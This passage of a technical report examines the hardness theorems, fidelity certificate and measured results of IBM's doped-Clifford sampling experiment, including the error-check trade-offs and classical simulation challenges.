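Because the program may get some values wrong, Martiel and colleagues use 6*d* + 1 points and the Berlekamp–Welch algorithm, a tool from error-correcting codes that recovers a polynomial even when some points are wrong. If the program is right for at least 8/9 of all the circuits, then in at least two-thirds of the random draws it is right at two-thirds or more of the points, which is enough for the algorithm to recover the polynomial. They conclude in Theorem S6 that computing the output probabilities exactly for 8/9 of these circuits is #P-hard.

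Strictly, the theorem is about circuits with truncated Taylor series in place of true rotations, which are extremely close to quantum circuits but not quite valid ones. *Closing gaps of a quantum advantage with short-time Hamiltonian dynamics* (2019) acknowledges the same limitation in its own proof. The limitation is minor here because Martiel and colleagues say that the technique also works for probabilities with an error of up to 2^(−poly(*n*)), where poly(*n*) is some polynomial in *n*.

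That tolerance is still tiny because the method measures a polynomial close to θ = 0 and extrapolates it to θ = 1, which can turn a small error in the measured values into an enormous one.

### The two conjectures

A practical sampler always makes some errors, which are usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a classical sampler is within 1/poly(*n*) of the ideal distribution, its error is spread over 2ⁿ bitstrings, so its probability for a typical string is off by only about 2⁻ⁿ/poly(*n*). Ruling out such a sampler by this method requires showing that the probabilities are hard to compute even to within that error.

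Theorem S6 and its extension fall far short of this. For 64 qubits, 2⁻ⁿ is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If the polynomial in the proved tolerance were *n*², the tolerance would be about 10⁻¹²³³. Martiel and colleagues therefore need two unproved assumptions:

- For typical circuits in the family, computing an output probability to within 2⁻ⁿ/poly(*n*) is #P-hard.
- The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

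If both are true, no efficient classical program can sample to within a distance of 1/poly(*n*) for typical random angles.

Random circuit sampling relies on the same two assumptions, except that the first concerns circuits with random gates instead of random angles. Boson sampling, in which experimenters send identical photons through a network of beam splitters, needs a similar assumption about the permanents of random matrices. (A permanent is like a determinant in which every term has a plus sign.) The proofs for these older schemes are closer to complete. *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (2024) shows that the probabilities in random circuit sampling are #P-hard to compute to within 2^(−n − O(n^δ)) for any δ above 0. To finish the proof, someone would have to replace the n^δ with a multiple of log *n*. Martiel and colleagues say such techniques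 may help with their circuits too, but they have not proved a similar result. The evidence that doped Clifford sampling is hard to simulate is therefore of the same kind as for random circuit sampling, but somewhat weaker.

The first assumption would be false if most bitstrings had probabilities far below 2⁻ⁿ, because a program could then output zero every time and be accurate enough. To check this, Martiel and colleagues numerically computed 2ⁿ Σ p(x)². It equals 1 for the graph state that the undoped circuit makes, where every string is equally likely. It rose towards 2, the value for fully random states, as they added T gates. In a fully random state, few strings have probabilities close to zero.

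*The magic cost of fermionic randomness* (2026) calculates that, in a sampling scheme based on fermions (particles such as electrons), always guessing the average probability comes within 25% of the true value about 19% of the time. An assumption of this kind can therefore be true only of programs that succeed more often than that.

### How well the theorems fit the experiment

A circuit with 64 qubits and 73 layers has 4,672 places for a Z rotation. If the angles were drawn at random from the whole circle, as in the proof, practically every place would contain a non-Clifford gate. The revised circuit has T gates in 314 places and only Clifford gates in the rest.

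IBM's team could easily have used Z rotations by random angles instead of T gates, since any place that allows a T gate allows any Z rotation. But rotations in the other places would have broken the error checks, so the checks cannot protect the typical circuits in the theorem. Martiel and colleagues do not prove that the family remains universal, or hard to simulate on average, when the rotations are confined to the permitted places.

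The permitted places for T gates are also mostly near the end of the circuit. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, found that only one of the revised circuit's 314 T gates is in the first 50 layers, while 278 are in the last ten. The circuit is almost a Clifford circuit for more than two-thirds of its length. Late T gates add little to the computation needed to simulate it. In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues reported that they had sampled from the revised circuit in about 14 minutes on eight graphics processors, with a higher fidelity than IBM's machine. IBM's team has since posted another circuit, with 35 T gates in its first 35 layers, which that method cannot feasibly sample from.

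The revised circuit is also too shallow for the universality proof to apply. On a ring of 64 qubits, the do-nothing sequence in the proof takes 192 rounds, or 384 CZ layers. The revised circuit has 73 CZ layers, which is too few to complete even one gate by this construction. Shallower circuits may well be hard to simulate for other reasons, but this proof provides no evidence that they are.

The theorems also don't cover the noise in IBM's machine. They rule out classical samplers that are perfect or, assuming the conjectures, nearly perfect, but IBM's machine is not nearly perfect. The fidelity bound for the revised circuit is 0.349, which guarantees only that the total variation distance between the machine's output and the ideal distribution is at most about 0.81. A classical program only has to match that guarantee. *Logarithmic-Depth Fermion Sampling* (2026) states that its own similar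 hardness theorem allows for numerical errors in computed probabilities but not for laboratory noise.

Go, Oh and Jeong (2026) showed in *Hardness and Complexity Transition of Noisy Random Circuit Sampling* that, under the usual conjectures, random circuit sampling remains hard with noise if the error rate per qubit and layer is at most of the order of log *n*/(*nd*), where *d* is now the number of layers. Above that level, classical computers can sample efficiently from many kinds of circuit, because the output becomes almost uniform. If the error rate stays fixed while the circuits grow, the task eventually becomes easy.

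Discarding the runs with detected errors lowers the effective error rate, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the fidelity of the remaining runs still falls as circuits get larger. The theorems compare classical computers with an ideal quantum computer, whose fidelity doesn't fall with circuit size.

### What a theorem about growth cannot settle

Go and colleagues' threshold also shows why it is hard to apply such results to a single circuit. For 64 qubits and 73 layers, log *n*/(*nd*) is about 0.0009. The threshold is only "of the order of" this value, which allows any constant factor, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a machine with an error rate of 0.0005 is on the hard or easy side of it.

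A proof that no polynomial-time method exists would also still allow a method whose running time grows exponentially but is short at 64 or 70 qubits. The method that Manabe and colleagues used on the first circuit takes time proportional to *nd* · 2^(*d*/2). This is exponential in the depth *d*, so its success does not contradict the theorems. At a depth of 70, 2^(*d*/2) is about 3 × 10¹⁰, and an array with that many entries fits in the memory of eight graphics processors. If the exponent were *d*, which the theorems equally allow, the array would be about 3 × 10¹⁰ times larger and would not fit in any existing computer.

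Hangleiter therefore treats an advantage that grows with the size of the problem and an advantage over the best classical attempt in practice as separate criteria. The theorems are evidence only for the first. Martiel and colleagues write of "algorithm-agnostic hardness guarantees", meaning guarantees that hold whatever method a classical computer uses. If the conjectures are true, such guarantees apply to the family of circuits as *n* grows, but not to any particular circuit. Martiel and colleagues wrote out the universality proof for an open line, the arrangement of the first circuit, and left the theoretical framework unchanged when they moved to a ring for the revised circuit. The theory therefore supports both circuits equally, and classical computers have now simulated both.

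## How the accuracy of the hard run is bounded

IBM's circuit makes a stabilizer state when its T gates are switched off, and the team can measure the machine's fidelity, or how close it came to that state. The fidelity is the average value of all the state's stabilizers, including their products, so the team can estimate it by measuring a random sample of them. This method, called direct fidelity estimation, needs no assumptions about the noise. The method stops working once all the T gates are on, because they spread the state over exponentially many Pauli operators, each with a tiny value that would take far too many runs to measure.

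Martiel and colleagues therefore measured the Clifford fidelity, F₁, and derived a limit on how much lower the doped fidelity, F₂, could be. The limit is their Theorem S1:

F₂ ≥ F₁ − Pr(harmless fault | accepted)

The last term is the probability that an accepted run, one that passed all the checks, contained a harmless fault. A harmless fault is an error that leaves the Clifford state unchanged but may damage the doped state. Both fidelities are for accepted runs only.

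### Sorting the faults

A fault here means the whole pattern of Pauli errors in one run, such as an X on qubit 12 after layer 30 together with a Z on qubit 40 after layer 51. Every run of the Clifford circuit belongs to one of four groups.

| What happened in the run | Passes the checks? | Fidelity with the ideal Clifford state |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | yes | 1 |
| Harmless fault | yes | 1 |
| Harmful fault | yes | 0 |
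| Detected fault | no | run discarded |

The fidelity is exactly 1 or 0 because the target is a stabilizer state. A fault carried to the end of the circuit becomes a single Pauli operator. If that operator is a stabilizer of the state, up to a minus sign, the state doesn't change. Otherwise it flips the value of at least one stabilizer from +1 to −1, and the resulting state has no overlap with the ideal one. F₁ is therefore the share of accepted runs with no fault or a harmless one.

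In an invented example, 1,000 runs pass the checks, of which 340 have no fault, 10 have a harmless fault and 650 have a harmful one, so F₁ is 0.35. If the same faults occur with the T gates switched on, the 340 fault-free runs produce exactly the ideal doped state. At worst, the 10 faults that were harmless now ruin the state completely and the 650 harmful ones still contribute nothing, so F₂ is at least the share of accepted runs with no fault, here 0.34.

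In symbols, the difference between the two fidelities is

F₂ − F₁ = −(1/p) Σ_harmless p(E)(1 − f₂(E)) + (1/p) Σ_harmful p(E) f₂(E)

Here p(E) is the probability of the fault E, p is the probability that a run passes the checks, and f₂(E) is the fidelity with the ideal doped state after that fault. The second sum cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only lower the estimate. The estimate is lowest when every f₂(E) in the first sum is 0, and setting them all to 0 gives the theorem.

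The limit does not depend directly on the number of T gates. It is the same for 5 T gates or 468, and for any other Z rotations in the same places. More T gates can still have an indirect drawback, because they need gaps in the checks. IBM's newest circuit, with many more early T gates, has 7 checks instead of 12, and Qiu and colleagues report a fidelity bound of 0.162 for it, compared with 0.349 for the revised circuit. They add that two circuits are too few to establish a trade-off.

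### Why the same runs pass

The derivation requires that the T gates not change which faults are accepted, and the rule for placing them ensures this. An X error that passes through a T gate gains a quarter turn. Later Clifford gates can spread this turn over many qubits, but it still commutes with every check measurement, so the syndrome stays the same however many T gates the error passes through.

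A run can pass the checks despite errors, because errors can cancel in the syndrome. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if errors occur independently, at least a fraction 2⁻ʳ of the runs of a circuit with *r* checks will pass, however noisy the circuit is. For the revised circuit, which has 12 checks, this minimum is about 0.024%. The machine's acceptance rate was about 0.04%, so a large share of the accepted runs may have passed by chance. The certificate therefore also needs a measured value of F₁.

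### How a harmless fault turns harmful

In an example with one qubit and no checks, a Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into the plus state, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. An X error swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, which leaves this state unchanged.

Now put a T gate between the Hadamard gate and the error. The ideal state is

(|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2

and the X error changes it to

(e^(iπ/4)|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

The overlap amplitude of the two states is ½(e^(iπ/4) + e^(−iπ/4)) = cos(π/4), or about 0.71. The fidelity is its square, 1/2. With two T gates in a row, the overlap is cos(π/2) = 0. The same error then reduces the fidelity to 0, so the theorem's worst case can happen.

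Doping can also make a fault less harmful. A Y error turns the plus state into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, up to a phase, which is orthogonal to the plus state. If a T gate acts on the plus state first, the same error leaves a fidelity of 1/2. The theorem ignores such gains, so the true F₂ may be higher than the bound and even higher than F₁.

An X error before the T gate has no effect because it acts on the ordinary plus state. More generally, a harmless fault stays harmless if all its errors occur before the first T gate. Almost all of the revised circuit's T gates come late, so most harmless faults near its start stay harmless. The theorem still counts them as fatal, which makes the bound somewhat pessimistic.

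### Why harmless faults are rare

A fault is harmless if pulling its errors back to the start of the circuit and multiplying them together leaves only Z operators, because Z leaves the all-zeros state unchanged. Each error contributes a string of *n* bits, with a 1 for every qubit on which its pulled-back form contains an X or a Y. The fault is harmless if these strings add up to zero modulo 2. A random 64-bit string is all zeros with probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

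Real faults are less random than that, especially when they consist of only a few errors. Martiel and colleagues consider a circuit with *n* qubits and *n* layers, which has on the order of *n*² places for an error. A single error gives an all-zeros string mainly if it is close to the start, and there are only about *n* such places, so the share of single errors that are harmless is on the order of 1/*n*. With two or more errors, the fault is harmless only if the last error's string matches the combined string of the others. If only a few places provide any given string, the harmless share is on the order of 1/*n*². With very many errors, the combined string should be close to random and the harmless share close to 2⁻ⁿ.

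A fault that is harmless for one random choice of the skeleton's S gates picks up extra Z operators under another choice, and later steps of the pull-back turn these into an essentially random operator. Noise could keep producing harmless faults deep in the circuit only if it depended on where the S gates were, and the theorem assumes that it does not.

The counting argument is not a complete proof. Martiel and colleagues assume that few places share the same string, and they expect, but do not prove, that the strings of many errors mix to near randomness. The phrase "on the order of 1/*n*" also allows any constant factor. For 64 qubits, 1/*n* is 1.6%, but a constant factor of ten would make it 16%.

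The team therefore estimated the probability for their actual circuits by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random trial many times. In each trial, the program draws a fault from a model of Pauli noise, carries it through the Clifford circuit, rejects it if a check detects it, and otherwise records whether it is harmless. This takes little computation because the simulated circuit contains no T gates. The team varied the strength of the noise and the mix of X, Y and Z errors, and found a fidelity loss of at most about 0.01. They subtracted the upper confidence limit of the loss from the lower confidence limit of F₁ to get the published bounds, 0.284 for the first circuit and 0.349 for the revised one.

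The theorem allows errors that are strongly correlated across qubits and layers, but the figure of 0.01 comes from particular noise models, and a very different kind of noise could produce more harmless faults. Even so, a loss ten times as large would leave the bound for the revised circuit above 0.2.

### Coherent errors and twirling

So far the noise has consisted of Pauli errors that either happen or don't, but real hardware often has other kinds of errors. A badly calibrated pulse may rotate a qubit slightly too far every time, which leaves it in a combination of "no error" and "X error", with an amplitude for each. Such errors are called coherent, and their amplitudes can add up.

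In the one-qubit example, suppose ten pulses after the T gate each rotate the qubit about X by an unwanted 0.1 radian. The total rotation is 1 radian, which lowers the fidelity by ½ sin²(0.5), or about 0.115. Without the T gate, the qubit would be in the plus state, which a rotation about X does not change, so the Clifford fidelity would not fall. If each pulse instead caused a random X error with the corresponding probability, sin²(0.05) or 0.25%, the chance of at least one error would be 2.5%, and Theorem S1 would limit the loss of fidelity to 0.025.

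Twirling turns coherent errors into random ones. The control software inserts a random Pauli gate before a noisy gate and a second Pauli gate after it, chosen so that the pair would have no net effect if the noisy gate were perfect. If the noisy gate rotates the qubit too far about X, some choices reverse the direction of the unwanted rotation and others leave it unchanged, so over many random choices the errors don't build up in one direction. A fault with amplitude *c* then behaves like a Pauli fault with probability |*c*|².

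IBM's team used 50 sets of random choices for each measurement. Twirling whole layers is more usual, but they twirled the CZ gates one at a time because the checks break up the regular layers and twirling whole layers would have added many gates. They acknowledge that their method may not suppress crosstalk between distant qubits.

Post-selection also leaves few runs per twirl (one set of random choices). In the main experiment on the revised circuit, the team ran each stabilizer measurement 5,000 times per twirl, and on average about two of those runs passed the checks. For some stabilizers, as many as 14 of the 50 twirls had no surviving runs. Martiel and colleagues prove that pooling the accepted runs still gives the right average as the number of twirls grows, even if each twirl contributes few runs, but with 50 twirls the cancellation is only approximate.

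Their Theorem S2 covers coherent errors without twirling. If both circuits have the same acceptance probability *p*, then

F₂ ≥ F₁ − q/p − |Ξ₂ − Ξ₁|/p

where *q* is the sum of |*c*|² over all harmless faults. Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ collect the interference between pairs of accepted faults in the Clifford and doped circuits. In the example with ten pulses, interference explains how the loss can reach 0.115 when the harmless faults alone would allow only 0.025. Exact twirling makes both interference terms zero, and the formula reduces to Theorem S1.

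Without twirling, Theorem S2 gives no usable number for the real experiment, because calculating Ξ₂ would require knowing the errors' amplitudes and simulating their effect on the hard circuit. Martiel and colleagues simulated a small case with 16 qubits, 16 layers and two checks. The loss stayed within the limit for Pauli noise even when they left the coherent errors untwirled. They attribute this to the circuit's own random gates, which scramble errors much as twirling does.

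The Pauli model does not cover some errors. In leakage, for example, a qubit leaves the states 0 and 1 for a higher energy level, and twirling does not turn that into a Pauli error. The team also measured unused qubits next to the circuit and discarded runs in which those qubits showed signs of certain correlated errors that depend on earlier events.

### T gates without pulses

The certificate relies on the assumption that the T gates add no noise. This is plausible because IBM's machine never physically performs a T gate.

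The machine rotates qubits with microwave pulses, and the phase γ of a pulse sets the axis of rotation, cos γ X + sin γ Y. A Z rotation followed by a pulse has the same effect as a pulse with a shifted phase followed by the Z rotation. The software can therefore postpone the Z rotation by shifting the phase of each later pulse. Z rotations pass through CZ gates unchanged, and one left over at the final measurement does not affect the result. A T gate, which is a Z rotation, thus takes no time and needs no pulse that could be miscalibrated. Martiel and colleagues put the remaining error, which comes from the clock that defines the phase, at less than 10⁻⁸.

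The experiment's design supports the assumption that the noise is the same in both circuits. The team ran a single circuit with adjustable Z rotations, which they set to zero for the Clifford version and to an eighth of a turn for the version with T gates. Both versions had the same pulse timing and the same random choices for twirling. The team interleaved the runs so that slow changes in the machine affected both.

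The one acknowledged gap is that changing the phase of a pulse can change the path along which it moves the qubit, and therefore the noise the qubit picks up. Martiel and colleagues note that this can harm the repeated pulses used to protect idle qubits, but ignore it for random circuits. Their circuits contain such pulses, so there may still be some effect.

The paper also gives statistical evidence that the T gates do not cause X, Y and Z errors equally often. If they did, the checks would catch many of the X and Y errors, and fewer runs would pass with T gates than without them. The two acceptance rates were statistically indistinguishable, though this is weak evidence on its own.

 

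Qiu and colleagues' figures for the first circuit imply that no check monitors the qubit at about 40% of the places that allow a T gate. In the revised circuit, runs that pass by chance would also hide part of any change in the acceptance rate. The T gates are applied without a physical pulse, which is the stronger reason to believe that they are noiseless.

### Noise that would defeat the certificate

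Martiel and colleagues describe two kinds of noise that would make their bound false. In the first, the T gates cause only Z errors, which the checks cannot detect, so the doped fidelity would fall without changing the syndromes. If each of the revised circuit's 314 T gates had a 0.2% chance of a Z error, roughly the error rate of a CZ gate, about 53% of the runs with no other faults would remain fault-free.

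They consider this physically unrealistic and argue that their tests with fewer T gates and with other Z rotations would have revealed it. The physical argument is convincing. Even if the T gates were as noisy as the machine's real one-qubit pulses, which have an error rate of about 0.02%, and all their errors were Z errors, they would spoil only about 6% of the fault-free runs.

The second kind of noise consists of errors that match the circuit's stabilizers. Such errors pass the checks and leave the Clifford state intact, so the team could measure a high F₁ while F₂ was low. Martiel and colleagues reply that this would require hardware noise correlated with global properties of the circuit, not merely with its gates and their arrangement. This is hard to dispute for natural noise. A typical stabilizer of such a highly entangled state involves many qubits in a pattern that depends on the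 random S gates, and nothing in the hardware would make errors follow that pattern. Small faults that happen to be harmless are more plausible, but the Monte Carlo simulation already counts them.

### Comparison with other benchmarks

Mirror benchmarking, another common way to estimate fidelity, runs a circuit forwards and then backwards, so a perfect machine would return to a known bitstring. The table compares its assumptions, as Martiel and colleagues describe them, with those of the certificate and cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB).

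| | Fidelity certificate | XEB | Mirror benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Pauli noise after twirling; may be strong, uneven and correlated | weak, similar across qubits, independent over time | no memory of earlier events, independent of the gate, uniform within each layer |
| Other requirements | noiseless T gates; noise independent of the random S gates | output spread over many bitstrings; ideal probabilities from a classical computer | a reversed version of the circuit |
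| Main data | full-size Clifford circuit | bitstrings from the hard circuit | circuit followed by its reverse |

The certificate allows a wider range of noise than the other two methods, but XEB has the advantage of using the hard circuit's output bitstrings, which the certificate does not use. Manabe and colleagues therefore point out that XEB and the certificate estimate different quantities.

In its blog post, IBM criticises earlier experiments for relying on "smaller or simplified circuits". The Clifford circuit is also simplified, but it improves on those circuits because it has the same size, timing and checks as the hard circuit, and a theorem limits how far the two circuits' fidelities can differ. IBM's phrase "rigorous lower bound" is fair only with the caveat that the bound depends on assumptions about the machine.

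### What a sceptic would still have to trust

Martiel and colleagues call the certificate device-dependent because it relies on assumptions about how the quantum computer works. It applies to the state the machine prepared, averaged over the accepted runs, not to the bitstrings the machine output.

Someone who distrusts the operators therefore has no reason to accept the certificate. Dishonest operators could simulate the Clifford measurements on a laptop, add noise to get a plausible fidelity and acceptance rate, and publish random bits as the output of the hard circuit, and the certificate would look exactly the same.

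Device-independent verification would prove that a quantum computer had produced the output by testing only the output, without assuming anything about the machine. For random circuits, it faces the same obstacle as any other efficient check of the output, though other researchers are trying to avoid it by hiding secrets in the circuits. Outsiders have since scored the published bitstrings of both IBM circuits, but they first had to calculate ideal probabilities that were supposed to be infeasible to compute.

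## What was measured on IBM's processor

The team ran both circuits on IBM Boston, a superconducting Heron r3 processor. The table draws on Martiel et al. and Manabe et al. A number in brackets is the standard error in the last digit, so 0.38(1) means 0.38 with a standard error of 0.01.

| | First circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 97 (70 data, 27 ancillas) | 76 (64 data, 12 ancillas) |
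| CZ gates, including the checks | 2,869 | 2,644 |
| Runs of the hard circuit | 3.5 million | about 3.6 million |
| Share of Clifford runs kept | 0.059% | 0.038% |
| Samples kept from the hard circuit | 2,051 | 1,389 |
| Sampling time | 16.1 minutes | 14 to 14.5 minutes |
| Clifford fidelity | 0.32(1) | 0.38(1) |
| The same, corrected for misread bits | 0.57(2) | 0.55(2) |
| Clifford fidelity without the checks | 0.0111(4) | 0.0029 |
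| Lower bound for the hard circuit | 0.284 | 0.349 |

The paper gives two sampling times for the revised circuit, 14 minutes in the text and 14.5 in a figure caption. The figure of 3.6 million runs is an estimate, calculated by dividing the number of samples kept by the share of Clifford runs kept. For the first circuit, a table in the supplement lists 972 seconds (16.2 minutes) for 3.5 million runs. That table divides a job's total machine time among its measurements in proportion to the number of runs in each.

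The "approximately 15 minutes" in IBM's press release covers only the sampling. Measuring the Clifford fidelity of the first circuit took another 20 million runs and 5,551 seconds, about an hour and a half, and the team also had to calibrate the processor. Leaving out this extra work is a fair way to time the sampling task, but getting the accuracy bound as well requires several times as many runs.

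### Preparing the processor

Error rates vary a good deal across one chip. On the layout used for the first circuit, the CZ gates between data qubits had an average error of 0.17%, with a range from 0.075% to 0.62%. A circuit has more than 2,000 of these gates, so the choice of qubits matters a lot.

For the first circuit, the team excluded every qubit with a one-qubit gate error above 0.5% or a readout error above 2.5%, and every connection with a CZ error above 1%. They searched the rest of the chip for the nine most promising lines of 70 qubits, then remeasured the gate errors on those lines, because a gate's error depends on which neighbouring gates operate at the same time. The revised circuit needed a ring of good qubits, which is harder to find than a line because the two ends have to meet.

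Before each experiment, the team recalibrated the control pulses. They also adjusted the voltage on an electrode at each qubit to keep microscopic defects in the material from absorbing the qubit's energy. They calibrated the CZ gates in batches, running the gates in each batch simultaneously but spacing them well apart, so that the calibration included some of the crosstalk of the real circuit. A CZ pulse leaves a lingering signal in its control line, which makes the next CZ gate rotate its qubits slightly too far. To cancel this, the team inserted a small Z rotation before each CZ gate, with an angle that depended on the time since the previous CZ gate.

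The revised circuit has 2,336 CZ gates for the computation and 308 that connect the ancillas, about 26 per check. Twirling these gates one at a time leaves some qubits idle for longer, so the schedule fills the idle time with pulse sequences that cancel slow drifts in the qubits' phase.

The processor also changes from hour to hour. During the measurements on the first circuit, the share of accepted runs fell gradually and recovered visibly when the team recalibrated the one-qubit gates and the readout halfway through one experiment. To expose the Clifford and hard circuits to the same changes, the team split the work into many small jobs. Each job used 5 of the 50 random choices for twirling and ran all the measurement settings in random order, with and without T gates. Every ten consecutive jobs covered all 50 choices once.

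### Direct fidelity estimation

The two-qubit state from the beginning of the report, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, is called a Bell state and shows how the team measured the Clifford fidelity. Besides X on both qubits and Z on both, its stabilizers include their product, which is Y on both qubits with a minus sign, and the operation of doing nothing. A perfect Bell state gives +1 for all four, and the fidelity of any other state is the average of the four values:

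F = (1 + ⟨XX⟩ + ⟨ZZ⟩ − ⟨YY⟩)/4

Here ⟨XX⟩ is the average result of measuring X on each qubit and multiplying the two outcomes.

Suppose a machine makes the Bell state correctly in 70% of its runs, has an X error on one qubit in 20%, and has a Z error on one qubit in 10%.

| What happened | Share of runs | XX | ZZ | −YY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 70% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| X error | 20% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
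| Z error | 10% | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The fidelity is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.7, which is exactly the share of runs without an error. Each kind of error flips two of the four stabilizers, so it cancels out of the average and leaves only the error-free runs. No single stabilizer would have been enough. For example, XX alone gives 0.8 because X errors do not flip it.

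The same is true of 64 qubits, where any Pauli error that changes the state flips exactly half of the stabilizers. There are 2⁶⁴ stabilizers, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to measure, but a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of their average. The sample size needed for a given precision does not grow with the number of qubits. To draw a stabilizer at random, the team took the 64 independent stabilizers that define the state, included each with probability one half, and multiplied the chosen ones together. The product specifies whether to measure X, Y, Z or nothing on each qubit. A one-qubit gate before the readout turns an X or Y measurement into an ordinary Z measurement, and the team multiplied the outcomes from the measured qubits.

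For the revised circuit, the team drew 80 stabilizers and ran the circuit 250,000 times for each, or 20 million times in all. Only 0.0383% of those runs passed the checks, leaving about 96 per stabilizer. Averaging 96 results of +1 or −1 gives each stabilizer's value an uncertainty of about 0.09. The 80 stabilizers together have about 7,700 accepted runs, which reduces the uncertainty of the overall average to roughly the 0.01 that Martiel and colleagues report. The small number of accepted runs is therefore a main source of the statistical error.

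### From 0.38 to 0.349

The published bound for the hard circuit comes from the pessimistic ends of two estimates:

- Clifford fidelity, lower limit: 0.38 − 1.96 × 0.01 ≈ 0.360
- loss from harmless faults, upper limit: 0.010 + 1.96 × 0.001 ≈ 0.012

The difference is 0.348, and the published 0.349 comes from the unrounded figures. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either one is wrong is at most 5%, which is what "95% confidence" means here. This confidence level accounts only for statistical error, not for the possibility that the assumptions about the machine's noise are wrong.

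The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve. The average of 80 independent values usually follows it closely, but 80 random stabilizers might by bad luck miss a small group with very low values. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages, gives a limit that holds however the values are distributed. For 80 values between −1 and +1, the probability that the measured average is too high by more than *t* is at most

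exp(−80t²/2)

This is 5% at an allowance of *t* = 0.27, which puts the lower limit on the Clifford fidelity at 0.11. Subtracting the loss caused by harmless faults leaves a limit of about 0.10 for the hard circuit. The corresponding limit for the first circuit was lower, at 0.037 for the worst of three Clifford measurements. The team would have needed about 15,000 stabilizers to reduce the allowance from 0.27 to 0.02.

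The normal approximation is much more accurate. Under Pauli noise, the stabilizer values would be most spread out if every faulty run had the same fault. Half of the stabilizers would then have the value 1 and the other half −0.24, and the standard error from 80 of them would be 0.07. Such a split would be obvious in the data, and even then the lower limit on the Clifford fidelity would be about 0.24. Real faults vary, and each kind flips a different half of the stabilizers, so the values cluster around the average. Without any statistical approximation, the lower limit for the Clifford circuit is still 0.11, which is far above zero.

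### Misread bits

Part of the missing fidelity comes from misreading the qubits, not from the computation. Misreading one qubit flips the sign of the product of the outcomes, and a typical stabilizer involves about three-quarters of the qubits, or 48 out of 64. If each had a 0.4% chance of being misread, the stabilizer's measured value would be about 0.68 times its true value.

The team measured this shrinkage separately with calibration circuits and divided it out. The corrected Clifford fidelity of the revised circuit is 0.55(2), so misread bits reduced the measured value to 69% of the corrected one. Martiel and colleagues sensibly left the correction out of the published bound. The correction relies on a model of the readout errors, and it can adjust an average over many runs but can't fix the misread bits in individual bitstrings.

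The revised circuit has the higher value before the correction, 0.38 against 0.32, but the two experiments are about equal after it, at 0.55(2) and 0.57(2). The revised experiment therefore prepared its state about as accurately as the first, and its higher bound came mainly from more reliable qubit readout.

### What the error checks gained

Without the checks, the revised circuit had a measured fidelity of 0.0029. With them it reached 0.38, which is 131 times higher.

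A rough calculation supports the lower figure. In their simulations of the experiment, Martiel and colleagues assumed a CZ error of 0.18%. The chance that 2,336 gates all succeed is then

(1 − 0.0018)²³³⁶ ≈ 0.015

The circuit also has about 4,800 one-qubit gates. If each has an error rate of 0.02%, the average on the first circuit's layout, they would reduce the fidelity to about 0.006, and misread bits would reduce it further to 0.004. Idle qubits slowly lose their state, which could easily account for the rest of the loss.

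The simulations also indicate that the accepted runs behaved as though the CZ error had been only 0.02%. This is the source of the tenfold reduction in gate error that Martiel and colleagues report. At that rate, the same formula gives

(1 − 0.0002)²³³⁶ ≈ 0.63

The formula ignores misread bits, so its result should be compared with the corrected measurement, 0.55. That measurement is a little lower, as expected if some other errors escape the checks. The tenfold claim can also be tested without the simulations, by attributing every error except misread bits to the CZ gates. The error per gate then falls from about 0.23% without the checks to 0.026% with them, a factor of nine, which supports the claim.

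The factor of 131 is less useful because it depends heavily on how badly the circuit performs without checks. The gain on the first circuit was only 29, although its final fidelity was similar and it had more than twice as many checks. The main difference was the unprotected fidelity, which was almost four times higher on the open line than on the ring. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari had reported gains of up to 236 in their earlier tests with up to 50 qubits.

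### The cost of discarding runs

The higher fidelity came with a sampling rate 990 times lower. The team kept about one in 2,600 runs of the protected circuit, which implies that it kept about 38% of the runs of the unprotected one. It discarded the rest of the unprotected runs because they showed signs of correlated errors. The processor made about 3,600 attempts per second on the first circuit, and it was fast enough to still deliver between one and two accepted samples per second on the revised one.

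If the checks removed only bad runs, a 131-fold gain in fidelity would come with a 131-fold loss of samples. The actual loss was almost eight times larger, so the protected circuit produced only about one-eighth as many good runs in the same time. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since every check adds gates that can fail. At an error rate of 0.18% per gate, the 308 extra CZ gates would spoil 43% of the runs that would otherwise have been good. The ancillas can also lose their state or be misread, and the longer schedule gives the data qubits more time to decay. For the first circuit, which had 27 ancillas and 454 extra gates, the same comparison of sample loss with fidelity gain shows about a 30-fold drop in good runs. The revised experiment lost considerably fewer of its good runs because it used fewer checks.

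This loss matters for the comparison with classical computers, because a classical computer does not have to get every sample right to imitate the output. It can imitate 1,389 samples with a fidelity of 0.38 by generating about 530 of them correctly and filling in the rest with random bits, which is essentially how Manabe and colleagues count the work. In the time the processor took to produce those samples, the unprotected circuit would have produced about 1.4 million with a fidelity of 0.0029, and imitating those would take about 4,000 correct ones. By this measure, the checks made the output easier to imitate for anyone who can simulate the circuit exactly.

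High fidelity makes approximate simulation harder, because methods that exploit noise work best when there is a lot of it. It also makes the output much easier to test. Under Hangleiter's rule, a test needs at least 1/F² samples, where F is the fidelity. For the unprotected circuit, that means calculating about 120,000 ideal probabilities just to tell the output from noise. At a fidelity of 0.38, the minimum is seven. When each probability takes a large classical computation, this difference can determine whether anyone outside IBM can check the result.

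*Spacetime mitigation of logical errors* (2026), from IBM's research laboratory in Rüschlikon, Switzerland, combines discarding runs with probabilistic error cancellation. In error cancellation, experimenters run randomly modified circuits and combine the results with positive and negative weights so that the errors cancel on average. The team simulated a model of interacting magnets with 22 data qubits and 27 check qubits. They estimated that the combined method needed up to 63 times fewer runs than error cancellation alone, even counting the discarded runs. Like other error mitigation, the method yields only averages, such as the magnetization, and not cleaner bitstrings.

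### Why larger circuits would not survive

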